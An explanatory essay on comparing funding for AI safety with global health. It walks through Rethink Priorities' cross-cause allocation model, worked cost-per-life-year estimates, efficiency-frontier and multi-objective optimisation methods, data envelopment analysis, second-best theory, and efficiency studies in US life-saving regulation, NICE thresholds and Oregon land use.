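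Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that the model first simulates each fund's results thousands or millions of times, in units that suit the fund, such as years of chicken suffering averted. The model then scores those results under several *worldviews*, which are sets of moral and factual assumptions about how much animals count, how much weight to give effects in six periods from the next few years to more than 500 years away, and how to treat long shots. Some worldviews treat extreme results as less credible and scale down the best 2.5% of the simulated results.

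The model uses six methods to find a compromise between the conflicting worldviews, including Nash bargaining, a formula from game theory for splitting the gains from an agreement. Each method divides the whole budget, and the final split is a weighted average of the six results. The model assumes a total budget of $200 million and allocates it in steps of $2 million. Each grant lowers the return on the next grant to the same fund.

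A simple example from Rethink Priorities shows the effect of those falling returns. It allocates $100 million in steps of $10 million under a single worldview. The first $10 million goes to the biosecurity fund Sentinel Bio. That makes a second grant there less attractive, so the next $10 million goes to the nuclear fund. After ten steps, biosecurity has $60 million and nuclear policy has $40 million, although the model doesn't require a balanced portfolio. The AI safety fund gets nothing under this worldview.

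At launch, the recommended split gave 46% to animal welfare, according to a reader's comment on Rethink Priorities' announcement. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the fund has since paid out its first round of grants, a little over $700,000. Rethink Priorities is less confident in how the model divides money among AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons than in the rest of the split, because that division depends on how likely each risk is to cause extinction.

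The weight on the distant future matters even more. In the comments on the launch, Rethink Priorities confirmed that even a modest weight on effects more than 500 years away makes the scores of the catastrophic-risk funds enormous. Five of the 14 worldviews, which together hold 30% of the credence, ignore everything beyond 100 years. The split therefore depends heavily on how the model resolves the disagreement between worldviews, and no evidence about grants can determine how it should do so.

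Another contested input is a 40% cut to the estimated returns of every fund that doesn't work on AI, to allow for the chance that AI makes its work pointless. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, said he chose 40% by informally asking several people and using his own judgment. He added that raising the cut to 90% would not move much more money to AI safety. That makes the exact number less important, but it is also a little worrying, because making almost everything else a tenth as effective ought to change the allocation a lot. Davis attributed the small effect to how risk attitudes, diminishing returns and the compromise between worldviews interact, and noted that the cut also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work.

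Nick Laing, a commenter, objected that the research team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks, and that a model with so many judgment calls could reflect its makers' preferences. Davis disputed this description of the team and argued that no organisation in effective altruism is unbiased on this question, and that publishing the assumptions lets critics find specific mistakes. Publication does help with that, but it helps less if dozens of small choices all lean slightly the same way, although Laing didn't identify any that did.

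Vasco Grilo found that Rethink Priorities' model, which is supposed to use marginal returns, bases its estimate for campaigns to free hens from cages on average returns from past work. Rethink Priorities explained the estimate in the comments under its *Cross-Cause Fund*. It combined two sources to get about 10 hens helped per dollar. An outside review of the charity The Humane League estimated 11 hens per dollar, with a range from 2 to 44. The charity's own figure was 2 hens per dollar. Rethink Priorities multiplied that figure by between 6 and 15 to allow for reforms that the campaigns had brought forward, then cut the result by 70% because the next dollar probably does less than past dollars did.

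The 70% cut was a rough guess, and it applied to only one of the two sources. Grilo suggested cutting the other too, though perhaps by less. Applying the full 70% cut to both would lower the estimate from about 10 hens per dollar to about 5. The estimate is this uncertain even though cage-free campaigning is an unusually easy case, since hens can be counted.

### The arithmetic of a training course

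To make the same kind of estimate for an AI safety course, suppose, with invented figures, that the course costs $1 million and takes 200 people, 30 of whom later work on AI safety. If 20 of those 30 would have done so anyway, the course has added 10 researchers. If each stays for five years, the course has produced 50 extra years of research at a cost of $20,000 per year.

The number who would have joined anyway matters most and is the hardest to find out. If it is 25 instead of 20, the course has added only five researchers and the cost per year doubles to $40,000. If the field has a fixed number of jobs and graduates take ones that other good candidates would have filled, the course may have added almost nothing.

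The estimate of $20,000 per extra year of research also leaves out the researchers' salaries. If a researcher costs an employer $150,000 a year, the extra year costs $170,000 in total, and the course accounts for less than an eighth of that. A funder that compares the course with a direct research grant has to include the salaries, even when somebody else pays them, because leaving them out will nearly always make training look like a bargain.

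The figure of $170,000 per year of research is still the cost of a proxy for reducing risk. To compare it with health spending, the funder also needs to know how much a year of research lowers the probability of catastrophe.

### How fast returns fall

If this year's plans hold, philanthropic giving to AI safety will more than triple between 2025 and 2026. How much an extra dollar then buys depends on how benefits grow with annual spending. If they grow with the logarithm of spending, an extra dollar in 2026 buys 31% of what it bought in 2025. If they grow with the square root, it buys 55%. If the field can triple in size without loss of quality, it buys as much as before.

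The value of an extra dollar may fall steeply as funding grows, because money can grow much faster than the number of people who know how to use it. It takes years to train a senior researcher, and a new organisation needs a founder and managers as well as a budget. The best projects may also already have backers. According to *Closing the LTFF*, few other funders made grants for AI safety when the Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017, but others have set up since. When several funders would support the same project, an extra dollar from one mostly frees a dollar of another's, so its effect depends on what the other funder does with that money. Rethink Priorities says such effects are hard to model and may be larger in fields with more money.

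The AI safety fund in its model provides some evidence. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* page says that the fund raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations, an average of about $617,000 each. The unspent $8.9 million is only weak evidence that good grants were hard to find, because a new fund needs time to spend its money.

The case against a steep fall starts with much larger grants. Coefficient's $160 million for Resolution is about 260 times the average grant from Longview's fund, so at least one funder thinks that a single organisation can use that much, though the grant only shows what the funder expected the money to achieve, not what it will achieve. A lot of safety research also consists of running experiments on AI models, which takes computing power, and funders can buy that without waiting for more researchers to be trained.

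Automated research would strengthen this argument, and growth economics helps show when. *The Economics of p(doom)* explains that adding machines alone can't keep an economy growing if machines and workers mainly need each other. Adding machines can sustain growth if they are good enough at replacing workers, because people can keep building computers but can't copy brains.

Suppose a safety study needs one senior researcher and $1 million of computing, and the field has 100 senior researchers with no other work. The first $100 million buys 100 studies. If nothing can replace a researcher, more money buys no more studies until somebody trains another researcher. But if $2 million of extra computing can do the researcher's job, every further $3 million buys one more study, so the return per dollar falls by two-thirds and then stays constant.

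Automation of this sort seems more plausible for running and checking experiments than for choosing them, so both sides could be right about different parts of the field. A funder could find that money for computing achieves as much as it did last year while money for new policy groups achieves much less. A single rate of return for "AI safety" would hide this difference, and a funder would do better to ask each programme what it would do with its next million dollars.

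### A range of returns

Estimating what another $100 million for AI safety would buy, in the same units as health spending, requires four numbers: the life-years at stake, the risk of catastrophe, the share of that risk that money could ever remove, and the share of the removable risk that this $100 million would remove.

The first quantity, the number of life-years at stake, is 320 billion if a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive and each would otherwise have lived another 40 years. This doesn't count people not yet born. Jones's paper gives a reasonable range for the risk and for the removable share.

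Nobody has measured the fourth number, the share of removable risk that another $100 million would remove. Jones's curve, on which spending a year's US GDP halves the removable risk, gives a low value of about 0.0002%. For a middle value of about 0.01%, suppose that the $1.85 billion planned for 2026 removes 1% of the removable risk and that the next $100 million is a fifth as effective as the average. For a high value of about 0.1%, suppose that the $1.85 billion removes 2% and that returns haven't fallen at all.

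With all three inputs at their middle values, spending $100 million lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.00005 percentage points. Multiplying that reduction by the 320 billion life-years at stake gives 160,000 life-years saved in expectation, at $625 each. The table shows how the cost per life-year changes when one input varies and the other two stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Cost per life-year, low to high |
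|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | $6,250 to $125 |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 20% | 50% | 80% | $1,560 to $390 |
| Share of the removable risk that $100 million removes | 0.0002% | 0.01% | 0.1% | $31,250 to $63 |

A life-year costs about $780,000 if every input is low and about $8 if every input is high, a difference of about 100,000 times. Both figures assume that the money does some good, but a safety project can also backfire, for example by making a dangerous system easier to sell.

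Whether $625 is a good price depends on what else the money could buy. If the life of an American with 40 years left to live is valued at $10 million, each life-year is worth $250,000. By that standard, the middle estimate is a bargain for the US government, even if it counts only Americans, which would raise the cost to about $14,700. But a foundation that can buy a year of healthy life for $100 would do less good by moving money from health to safety at $625. The same estimate can therefore support higher public spending on AI safety and count against taking the money from global health charities.

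A funder that believes the risk is 5% and that $100 million can remove 0.1% of the removable part would conclude the opposite, because safety would cost about $13 per life-year. No available evidence rules out either funder's assumptions.

Much of this uncertainty cancels out when a funder compares two safety programmes. The size of the risk, the share of it that can be removed and the number of lives at stake multiply both estimates equally, so the funder only has to judge which programme removes more of the risk per dollar. The same is true when two budgets each trade safety against health. If the true risk is ten times higher than expected, a unit of safety is worth ten times as much in both budgets, so any difference in the rates at which they trade safety for health remains and can still be exploited.

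## How to draw an efficiency frontier

To draw an efficiency frontier, an analyst needs a list of programmes, the cost of each one, and an estimate of what each adds to every goal. Suppose a foundation has $100 million and five programmes to choose from. It can fund each programme once, in full, or not at all. (The letters now stand for single programmes, not for whole allocations as they did earlier.)

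| Programme | Cost | Safety | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40m | 8 | 0 |
| B | $40m | 0 | 8 |
| C | $40m | 5 | 5 |
| D | $20m | 3 | 0 |
| E | $20m | 0 | 3 |

The foundation currently funds A, B and D, which together yield 11 units of safety and 8 of health, written (11, 8). This looks sensible because A buys the most safety per dollar, B buys the most health per dollar, and D uses the remaining $20 million.

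There are 32 ways to combine five programmes, including funding none of them, and 25 of these cost $100 million or less. Most of the 25 leave enough money for another programme. The nine that don't are:

| Set | Cost | Safety | Health | A set that dominates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+C+D | $100m | 16 | 5 | none |
| A+C+E | $100m | 13 | 8 | none |
| B+C+D | $100m | 8 | 13 | none |
| B+C+E | $100m | 5 | 16 | none |
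| A+B+D (current) | $100m | 11 | 8 | A+C+E |
| A+B+E | $100m | 8 | 11 | B+C+D |
| A+D+E | $80m | 11 | 3 | A+C+D |
| B+D+E | $80m | 3 | 11 | B+C+E |
| C+D+E | $80m | 8 | 8 | A+C+E |

The first four sets form the frontier. B and D together are not on it, because the foundation could fund C and E instead for the same $60 million and gain 2 units of safety with no change in health. Every efficient set includes C, which is easy to overlook because it isn't the best programme for either goal. If A and B could each run at half size, that $40 million would yield (4, 4), while C yields (5, 5).

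Analysts can list every combination when there are only five programmes. But 30 programmes have more than a billion combinations, so analysts use search procedures to look for good ones.

### Ranking programmes by cost-effectiveness

Ranking is the simplest procedure. It suits a funder who has one goal, or who has already merged several goals into one measure, and wants to know which programmes a fixed budget should cover. Weinstein and Zeckhauser describe it for a government agency:

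1. Divide each programme's benefit by its cost.
2. Sort the programmes from the highest ratio to the lowest.
3. Fund them in that order until the money runs out, paying for only part of the last one if necessary.

In their example, the agency has a budget of 70 units and five projects with benefit-cost ratios of 4, 2.5, 2, 1 and 0.75. The first two projects cost 50 units together, and the remaining 20 units pay for two-thirds of the third, which costs 30. The total benefit is 180. The critical ratio is again 2. This is also the *shadow price* of the budget, which is the benefit added by one more unit of money, since that unit would go to the part-funded project. An official who knows the shadow price can judge a small new proposal without redoing the ranking. The proposal is worth funding if it returns more than 2 units of benefit per unit of money.

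For the foundation, ranking by safety alone puts A first (2 units per $10 million), then D (1.5), then C (1.25). These three cost exactly $100 million and yield (16, 5). Ranking by health alone leads to B, E and C, which yield (5, 16). These two results are the ends of the frontier, and neither ranking produces the improvement at (13, 8).

The procedure can also miss the frontier when programmes are all-or-nothing. Weinstein and Zeckhauser assume that the agency can fund any fraction of a project at constant returns. Suppose the foundation's budget falls to $80 million and it ranks its all-or-nothing programmes by safety. It funds A and D, but can't afford C with the remaining $20 million, so it funds E instead, for a total of (11, 3). But A and C together also cost $80 million and yield (13, 5), which is better on both goals. The loss is always smaller than the benefit of the first programme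 that didn't fit, so it matters little to a funder with hundreds of small grants and a lot to one with five big ones.

Ranking also assumes that programmes are independent. If D trains the researchers that A hires, neither has a ratio of its own, so the analyst has to rank the pair as one programme.

### Searching for the whole frontier

*Multi-objective optimisation* is a family of methods for finding the combinations that no other affordable combination dominates. The best-known member is the *weighted sum*, which *ParetoChat* (2026) traces to a 1963 paper by Zadeh. The analyst chooses a weight for each goal and finds the affordable set with the highest score:

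maximise (weight on safety × safety) + (weight on health × health), with total cost ≤ $100 million

Trying other weights may not reveal the rest of the frontier. If safety has a weight of 2 and health a weight of 1, A+C+D scores 37, A+C+E 34, B+C+D 29 and B+C+E 26. Reducing the weight on safety to 1.01 narrows the gaps, but A+C+D still scores highest. Once health has the larger weight, B+C+E scores highest. An analyst could therefore try a hundred different unequal weights and find only these two sets. When the weights are exactly equal, all four efficient sets score 21, but a program that returns a single answer will show only one of them.

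A graph shows why. With safety on one axis and health on the other, the four efficient sets lie on a straight line. Choosing weights is like fixing the angle of a ruler and sliding it outwards until it touches the last point. The ruler last touches one end of the line, unless it is exactly parallel to the line, in which case it touches all four points at once.

*Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) separates efficient points into three types. *Supported extreme* points are the corners of the frontier's outer edge, like (16, 5) and (5, 16). *Supported non-extreme* points lie on the edge between corners, like (13, 8) and (8, 13). *Unsupported* points lie inside the edge, and no weights will select them.

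A small change to the example produces an unsupported point. If C yields 4 units of safety instead of 5, B+C+D falls to (7, 13) and no longer dominates A+B+E at (8, 11), which becomes efficient. But no weighting selects A+B+E, because A+C+E scores higher when safety's weight is at least as large as health's, and B+C+D scores higher otherwise. Such cases are common when choices come in whole units. *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) reports that most efficient solutions to these problems may be unsupported, and *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) notes that their number can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. An analyst who relies on weights could tell a foundation that it must choose between two lopsided allocations when several balanced ones are available.

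The *floor-constraint* method avoids this. (Mathematicians call it the epsilon-constraint method.) The analyst maximises one goal while requiring at least a set amount of the other:

maximise safety, with health ≥ the floor and total cost ≤ $100 million

To trace the foundation's whole frontier, the analyst raises the floor step by step:

1. With no floor on health, the most safety comes from A+C+D, at (16, 5).
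2. With health above 5, it comes from A+C+E, at (13, 8).
3. With health above 8, the most safety available is 8 units. Both A+B+E and B+C+D reach it, so the analyst holds safety at 8 and maximises health, which leaves B+C+D, at (8, 13).
4. With health above 13, it comes from B+C+E, at (5, 16). No affordable set has more than 16 units of health, so the search ends.

Ties like the one in step 3 are a common source of error. A program that stopped at the first set with 8 units of safety might report A+B+E, although B+C+D dominates it. The method can find every efficient point, including the unsupported ones, if it handles ties correctly.

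A foundation can look for improvements to its current allocation without drawing the whole frontier or deciding what a unit of safety is worth. It can set a floor of 8 units of health, which it already produces, and maximise safety, which leads to A+C+E. If that search had found nothing better than the current 11 units of safety, the foundation could have held safety at 11 and maximised health. If neither search finds an improvement, the current allocation is efficient among the programmes on the list.

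Weights and floors are interchangeable when programmes can run at any size with constant returns. Weinstein and Zeckhauser show that the shadow price of a floor then equals the ratio of weights that would lead to the same allocation. The choice between them matters when programmes are all-or-nothing or have increasing returns.

### Comparing organisations with their best peers

Both of these procedures depend on forecasts of what programmes will achieve, whereas data envelopment analysis uses records of what organisations have already achieved. An analyst can use it to find which organisations get less from their resources than their peers do. *Data Envelopment Analysis* (Ray, 2014) describes the method as a form of benchmarking. It is "nonparametric", meaning the analyst doesn't have to assume a formula that links inputs to outputs.

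Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes (1978), in *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units*, designed the method for nonprofit and public bodies, whose outputs often have no market price. One of their examples is a set of schools in Follow Through, a US federal education programme. The schools' outputs include arithmetic scores, pupils' attitudes, and physical skills such as treading water in a swimming pool. No market sets the value of treading water against arithmetic, so Charnes and colleagues let the data choose the weights:

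1. Record the inputs (such as money or teachers' hours) and outputs of every organisation.
2. Pick one organisation and find the weights that give it the highest possible ratio of weighted outputs to weighted inputs. The same weights must not give any organisation a ratio above 1.
3. Record that ratio as its score, and repeat for every other organisation.
4. Check any organisation that scores 1 for *slack*, which is output it could still add, or input it could still save, without giving up anything else.

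In symbols, the score of organisation 0 is the largest possible value of

(u₁y₁₀ + u₂y₂₀ + …) / (v₁x₁₀ + v₂x₂₀ + …)

where the *y*s are its outputs, the *x*s are its inputs, and the *u*s and *v*s are the weights, none of which can be negative. Charnes and colleagues convert this into a linear programme, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

Suppose four other foundations also spend $100 million each, and each has chosen one of the four efficient sets. The foundation that funds A, B and D scores highest when safety and health have equal weights. Its weighted output is then 19, compared with 21 for its peers, so it scores 19/21, or about 0.90. With all the weight on safety, it would score only 11/16, or 0.69. Even with the weights that favor it most, it gets about 10% less than its peers from the same money.

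The implied target is less useful because no $100 million set of grants produces it. Raising both of the foundation's outputs by the same proportion until it matches its peers gives (12.2, 8.8), a blend of roughly 65% A+C+D and 35% B+C+E. The only achievable improvement is A+C+E, which adds nothing to health. The standard method assumes that organisations can operate at any scale and achieve any mixture of their peers' results, which is more reasonable for schools with hundreds of pupils than for a foundation with five large grants.

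Slack matters because favourable weights can give a wasteful organisation a perfect score. Another foundation might fund A, C and D but manage C badly and get (16, 4) instead of (16, 5). With no weight on health, it matches the best of its peers and scores 1, although it wastes a unit of health. Charnes and colleagues therefore call an organisation efficient only if it scores 1 and has no slack.

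A high score can also reflect weak peers. If the only two foundations were the current one and another that funds A, B and E, both would score 1, although each could fund a better set. Small samples make this worse, because an organisation with few peers and many outputs will often be the best at something. *Preface to Topics in Data Envelopment Analysis* raises the related problem of degrees of freedom when choosing whether to compare, for example, whole US Air Force wings or smaller squadrons. The method would be hard to apply to AI safety, because there are few comparable institutes and most of their output can only be measured by proxies.

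Charnes and colleagues designed the score for managers who can't move resources to other programmes, and they call it a measure of "distance" rather than "direction". Legislators still have to choose the direction, including whether to run a programme at all. A safety institute with a perfect score is using its budget at least as well as its peers, but the score doesn't show whether the institute should get more money than a malaria programme.

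### When the estimates are wrong

The gain from switching to A+C+E depends on forecasts. Suppose C's safety yield could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 7 units, with everything else unchanged.

| C's safety yield | A+C+E | Compared with the current (11, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | (15, 8) | 4 more units of safety |
| 5 | (13, 8) | 2 more |
| 4 | (12, 8) | 1 more |
| 3 | (11, 8) | no difference |
| 2 | (10, 8) | 1 fewer |

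Both sets include A, so errors in its forecast don't affect the choice between them. The foundation only has to compare B and D, which yield (3, 8), with C and E, which yield (5, 8). Switching to C and E is an improvement unless C falls short of its forecast by 40% or more, which would reduce the 5 to 3 or less.

Health has no such margin. Both pairs are forecast to yield 8 units, so the switch becomes a tradeoff if C produces 4.9 units of health instead of 5. The same happens if E produces less than forecast or B would have produced more. If errors in the health forecasts are equally likely to go either way, the chance that the switch reduces health is about one half. If every safety yield between 2 and 7 is equally likely, the chance that the switch increases safety is 80%. The table of sets makes the switch look certain to increase safety without reducing health, but if the safety and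 health errors are independent, the chance of that is only 40%.

A funder can give up some of the gain on one goal to leave a margin for error on the other. If A could shrink slightly and E could grow, moving $2 million from A to E at their average yields would change (13, 8) to (12.6, 8.3). Safety would still be higher than under the current allocation, and health could fall 0.3 units short of this projection without dropping below its current level.

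### What happens when more goals count

Adding a goal can move a dominated allocation onto the frontier. For example, the foundation's current set would be on the frontier if programme B also produced one unit of biosecurity and the other programmes produced none.

Dominance quickly becomes rare as independent goals are added. Suppose two allocations cost the same and are equally likely to do better on each goal. With two goals, the chance that one allocation dominates the other is 50%. With five goals it is about 6%, and with ten about 0.2%. Real goals are rarely independent, and adding a goal that is closely correlated with an existing one reduces dominance much less. For example, adding child deaths from malaria to a list that already includes all malaria deaths would probably leave most dominated allocations dominated.

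People can therefore influence the result by choosing which goals to list. Someone defending a wasteful allocation can keep adding goals until no alternative dominates it, and a reformer can leave out the goal that a reform would harm. Agreeing on the goals before anyone calculates the results makes both harder to do.

More goals also require more computation. An analyst who maximises one of five goals and tries ten floor levels for each of the other four has 10,000 problems to solve. Giagkiozis and Fleming (2015), in *Methods for Multi-Objective Optimization*, note that researchers often recommend decomposing a problem with many goals into many single-goal problems whose solutions together approximate the frontier.

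### The theory of second best

The last difficulty comes from factors the analyst's table leaves out. In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition for efficiency cannot be met, meeting the others is, in general, no longer desirable. Correcting one distortion while others remain can therefore make the whole economy worse off.

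Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, gives a numerical example with three goods that consumers value equally. The first good is untaxed, and the second has a 10% tax that the government can't remove. That tax pushes people towards the third good, and a small tax there partly offsets this. The best rate on the third good is 4.8%, whereas it would be zero if the second good were untaxed. If the third good's tax is below 9.8%, abolishing it reduces welfare.

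Something similar could happen in AI safety. Suppose a public evaluation office can't raise its salaries and a nonprofit has a pointless hiring freeze. The nonprofit lifts the freeze and hires ten evaluators away from the office. Each produced 3 units of safety at the office but produces only 2 at the nonprofit, so safety falls by 10 units. The freeze was wasteful, but it had kept the nonprofit from hiring away staff while the salary cap prevented the office from competing for them. Without the cap, the office might have matched the nonprofit's offers and kept its staff, and the nonprofit would have had to recruit from elsewhere.

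The five-programme example has a milder version of the problem. Moving from A+B+D to A+C+E takes two swaps, C for B and E for D. If a contract ties the foundation to D, it can make only the first swap, which gives (16, 5) and lowers health by 3 units. Making only the second gives (8, 11) and lowers safety by 3 units. An analyst who recommends the full switch should therefore check that the foundation can make both swaps.

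The theory allows some partial reforms. If one of three budgets can't change, changing the other two can still produce gains if their exchange rates differ and the changes don't affect what the third achieves. Partial reform becomes risky when the budgets interact, for example because they compete for the same researchers or because one programme relies on another's results.

Economists disagree about what to do when nobody knows how the interactions work. In 1977 Yew-Kwang Ng argued for following the textbook rule anyway. He assumed that welfare falls faster and faster as a policy moves away from its best setting. Other distortions may have shifted that setting, but if the policymaker can't tell in which direction, a step the wrong way would reduce welfare more than a step the right way would raise it. Lipsey replies that real policymakers seldom start from the textbook setting, and that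 by the same reasoning they should stay wherever they are. He also rejects Ng's assumption about welfare, because even a tax high enough to end all sales of peanuts can't reduce a country's welfare to zero. The damage must therefore level off eventually, and beyond that point Ng's argument no longer supports staying put.

Lipsey's objection to Ng seems right, but on its own it would leave an analyst with very little to recommend. Lipsey's solution is to ask narrower questions, such as which policy achieves a given cut in pollution at the lowest cost, or where a new bridge would reduce congestion the most. Which grants produce the most safety while keeping health at 8 units is a question of this kind. The foundation can answer it without modelling the whole economy, but it still has to find out whether the people C plans to hire already work for A.

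## What efficiency studies have found in public policy

Several researchers have compared what a country does with the best it could have done for the same money, and they usually report a large gap. Some of the estimates rest on limited data, and governments have seldom closed the gap even where it looks real.

### More years of life for the same money

In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), Tammy Tengs and John Graham of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis asked how many more lives the US could save without spending more. The only goal they considered was saving years of life, so their frontier shows the most life-years that each level of spending could save.

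Tengs and Graham drew on an earlier survey led by Tengs, *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), which gathered published estimates for 587 measures. The median measure cost $42,000 per life-year. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per life-year. For the 185 measures with national figures, they asked experts what share of the people who could benefit already received each one, and used the answers to estimate current spending and the life-years it saved. They then hypothetically reallocated the same total, starting with the cheapest life-years.

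In a later account for NCPA, a US think tank, Tengs reports that the 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 life-years. The same money could have saved 1,230,000 life-years. She puts the loss at about 60,000 lives a year.

She also takes ten of the measures, which together cost $210 million a year, and shows what the same sum would achieve under different spending rules.

| Rule for spending $210 million | Life-years saved |
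|---|---|
| Current pattern | 7,645 |
| Most people affected first | 8,999 |
| Largest total benefit first | 8,357 |
| Cheapest programme first | 8,367 |
| Lowest cost per life-year first | 9,325 |

All four rules, even the one based only on programme cost, do better than the current pattern. Across the full set, Tengs found no relationship between a measure's cost-effectiveness and how widely the country used it.

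Two measures show how lopsided the spending was. Controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per life-year, while screening and treating black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236. The screening did not reach 20% of these newborns. Moving $45,000 a year from the plants to screening would have covered all of them and added 192 life-years. Based on the average cost per life-year at the plants, the cut there would have lost about three days of life. The shift is an improvement if the goal is total life-years, although people near the plants would be very slightly worse off.

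The main criticism is that much of the money was never spent. Heinzerling (2002) points out in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put only 11 of these into effect. It had rejected or never proposed most of the other 79. Yet Tengs told the Senate that the study assumed zero use for only 20 measures, so it must have counted at least 59 of those 79 as at least partly in use. Tengs replied that, according to the experts, some controls might be in use without a rule requiring them. Heinzerling finds it implausible that firms would adopt such expensive controls voluntarily.

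She also objects that the study counts some measures more than once, including controls at phosphorus plants, which appear five times, and that it leaves out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems. It also discounts future years of life by 5% a year, so a year of life 42 years from now counts as about an eighth of a year. Pollution controls score badly under this discounting because they mostly prevent cancer, which tends to strike late in life and long after exposure.

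The missing money may affect the overall result less than this suggests. The 139 government regulations in the study cost $4.11 billion, less than a fifth of the total, and presumably include the 90 environmental measures. Under the best allocation of the $21.4 billion, the last life-year saved costs about $600,000. If each life-year saved by the final $4.11 billion costs at least $100,000, losing all of that money would reduce the 1,230,000 life-years saved by at most about 41,000.

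The experts' guesses about medical care probably matter more, because over half of the possible gain comes from medicine. The gain would shrink if doctors were already providing more of that care than the experts thought, or if the patients not yet receiving it cost more to reach than those who were. A doubling of life-years is therefore doubtful, but a substantial gain was probably possible.

Nobody carried out the full reallocation. Graham came closer than most analysts do, because he became head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Within a year he had sent two rules back to the EPA for what he called inadequate analysis. But that office can only block a costly rule, not give the money to a clinic. Heinzerling reports that shifting resources within the EPA would have produced less than 2% of the gain.

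### The care that a new drug displaces

When England's National Health Service (NHS) pays for a new drug from a fixed budget, it has to give up some other care. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges drugs by their cost per *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, which is one year of life in full health. In 2015, NICE used a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

*Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* (Claxton, Rice and colleagues, 2015) estimates how much health the NHS loses when it cuts other care to pay for a drug. The researchers compared primary care trusts, the local bodies that then held NHS budgets. Trusts divided their money differently among 23 categories of care, so the researchers could estimate how extra spending in a category changed deaths from the diseases it covered. They then estimated how a change in the whole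 budget would spread across the categories, and converted the results into quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). They concluded that the NHS was producing a QALY for about £12,936 at 2008 spending levels.

On that estimate, many approvals reduced the nation's health. A million pounds spent on a drug at £30,000 per QALY buys about 33 QALYs, but the same million would have bought 77 elsewhere in the NHS, so approving the drug loses 44 QALYs. At £20,000 per QALY, the loss is 27.

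The estimate is hard to get right. Trusts with sicker populations may spend more and still have more deaths, so a simple comparison could make health care look harmful. Deaths are also a poor measure of pain or disability, which a QALY is supposed to include. The Office of Health Economics (OHE, 2015) says the researchers had to rely on many strong assumptions because they lacked data. Barnsley, Karlsberg-Schaffer and Sussex, in *Critique of CHE Research Paper 81*, call the study an excellent attempt at a difficult question but argue against lowering the threshold to £12,936.

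The OHE receives money from the trade association of British drug companies, which have an interest in a high threshold. But one of Claxton's co-authors worked at the OHE, and she and several other co-authors had done research or consultancy for life sciences companies, so funding alone is a poor guide to who is right.

NICE did not lower its threshold, and in December 2025 the UK government announced that the range would rise to £25,000–£35,000 as part of a deal with the US on medicine prices and tariffs. Prices have risen a lot since 2008, so the new range isn't directly comparable with Claxton's estimate of £12,936, but that estimate supports a lower threshold. A million pounds buys 29 QALYs at the top of the new range, compared with 33 at the top of the old one.

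Ministers may think that trade and investment by drug companies are worth some lost health. If so, the higher threshold is a tradeoff between goals, and a study that counts only QALYs can't show that it is wasteful. Extra money for the NHS could protect other patients, but it would have to come from some other use.

### Room for more species and more income

Land use offers a closer parallel to safety and health because it involves two goals that have no common market measure. In *Where to Put Things?* (2008), the economist Stephen Polasky and colleagues drew a frontier for species conservation and landowner income in Oregon's Willamette Basin.

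Polasky's *Valuing Nature* explains how researchers scored each possible pattern of land use. A biological model estimated the survival chances of 267 species of land vertebrates from the habitat each species can use, the area a breeding pair needs, and how well the animals can move between patches. Adding up these chances gives the number of species expected to survive, so ten species that each have a 90% chance add nine to the total. An economic model added up the present value of crops, timber and housing on every parcel. The researchers then searched for the patterns expected to preserve the most species at each level of income.

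The 1990 landscape was well inside the frontier. Polasky says that both species conservation and economic value could have risen "substantially". Much of the potential gain came from rare habitats, such as prairie and oak savanna, on land with little commercial value. Saving every species would have been expensive, because the last few needed land that was valuable for other uses.

Some people would still object to the efficient plans, which have less farmland and more rural housing than the real basin. A county that values farming for its own sake would count that as a loss. Portland State University's *Where to Put Things* also notes that the model gives conserved land no economic return. This probably understates the value of conservation, since wild land can also store carbon and purify water.

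A later analysis of the same basin added goals such as water quality, flood control and carbon storage. A plan that favoured conservation did better than two other plans on every measure except landowners' income. When landowners were also paid for storing carbon, their income was highest under the conservation plan too. Someone has to fund those payments, though, so society gains only if the carbon storage is worth what it costs.

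A newer study extends the method to whole countries, with biodiversity, climate and income as the goals. Natural Capital Alliance reports that most countries lie well inside their frontiers. According to UC Santa Barbara, the researchers also modelled the cost of moving land from one use to another, which makes the estimated gains more credible than if they had only compared finished land-use maps.

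No single body could rearrange the Willamette Basin to match the frontier, because the land has many owners. Governments can offer to pay owners to conserve their land, but *Efficiency of incentives to jointly increase carbon sequestration and species conservation* (Nelson, Polasky and colleagues, 2008) found that this might capture little of the gain. The study simulated payments under five eligibility rules, with budgets of $1 million, $5 million and $10 million a year. Every result fell well inside the frontier because the wrong owners enrolled.

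Lewis, Plantinga and colleagues (2011), in *The Efficiency of Voluntary Incentive Policies for Preventing Biodiversity Loss*, examine two causes of inefficiency. Owners may know what their land is worth to them when the government doesn't, and the value of a habitat depends on what the neighbours do with their land. In slides on this work, *Integrating Ecological and Economic Models in the Analysis of Ecosystem Services*, Polasky (2009) reports that no payment scheme did particularly well on a small budget, but some carefully targeted schemes came close to the best possible result on large budgets. Conservation in the basin has increasing returns, because a population may survive only once it has enough connected habitat. A small budget spread over many parcels can therefore achieve very little, much like money that half-funds several institutes.

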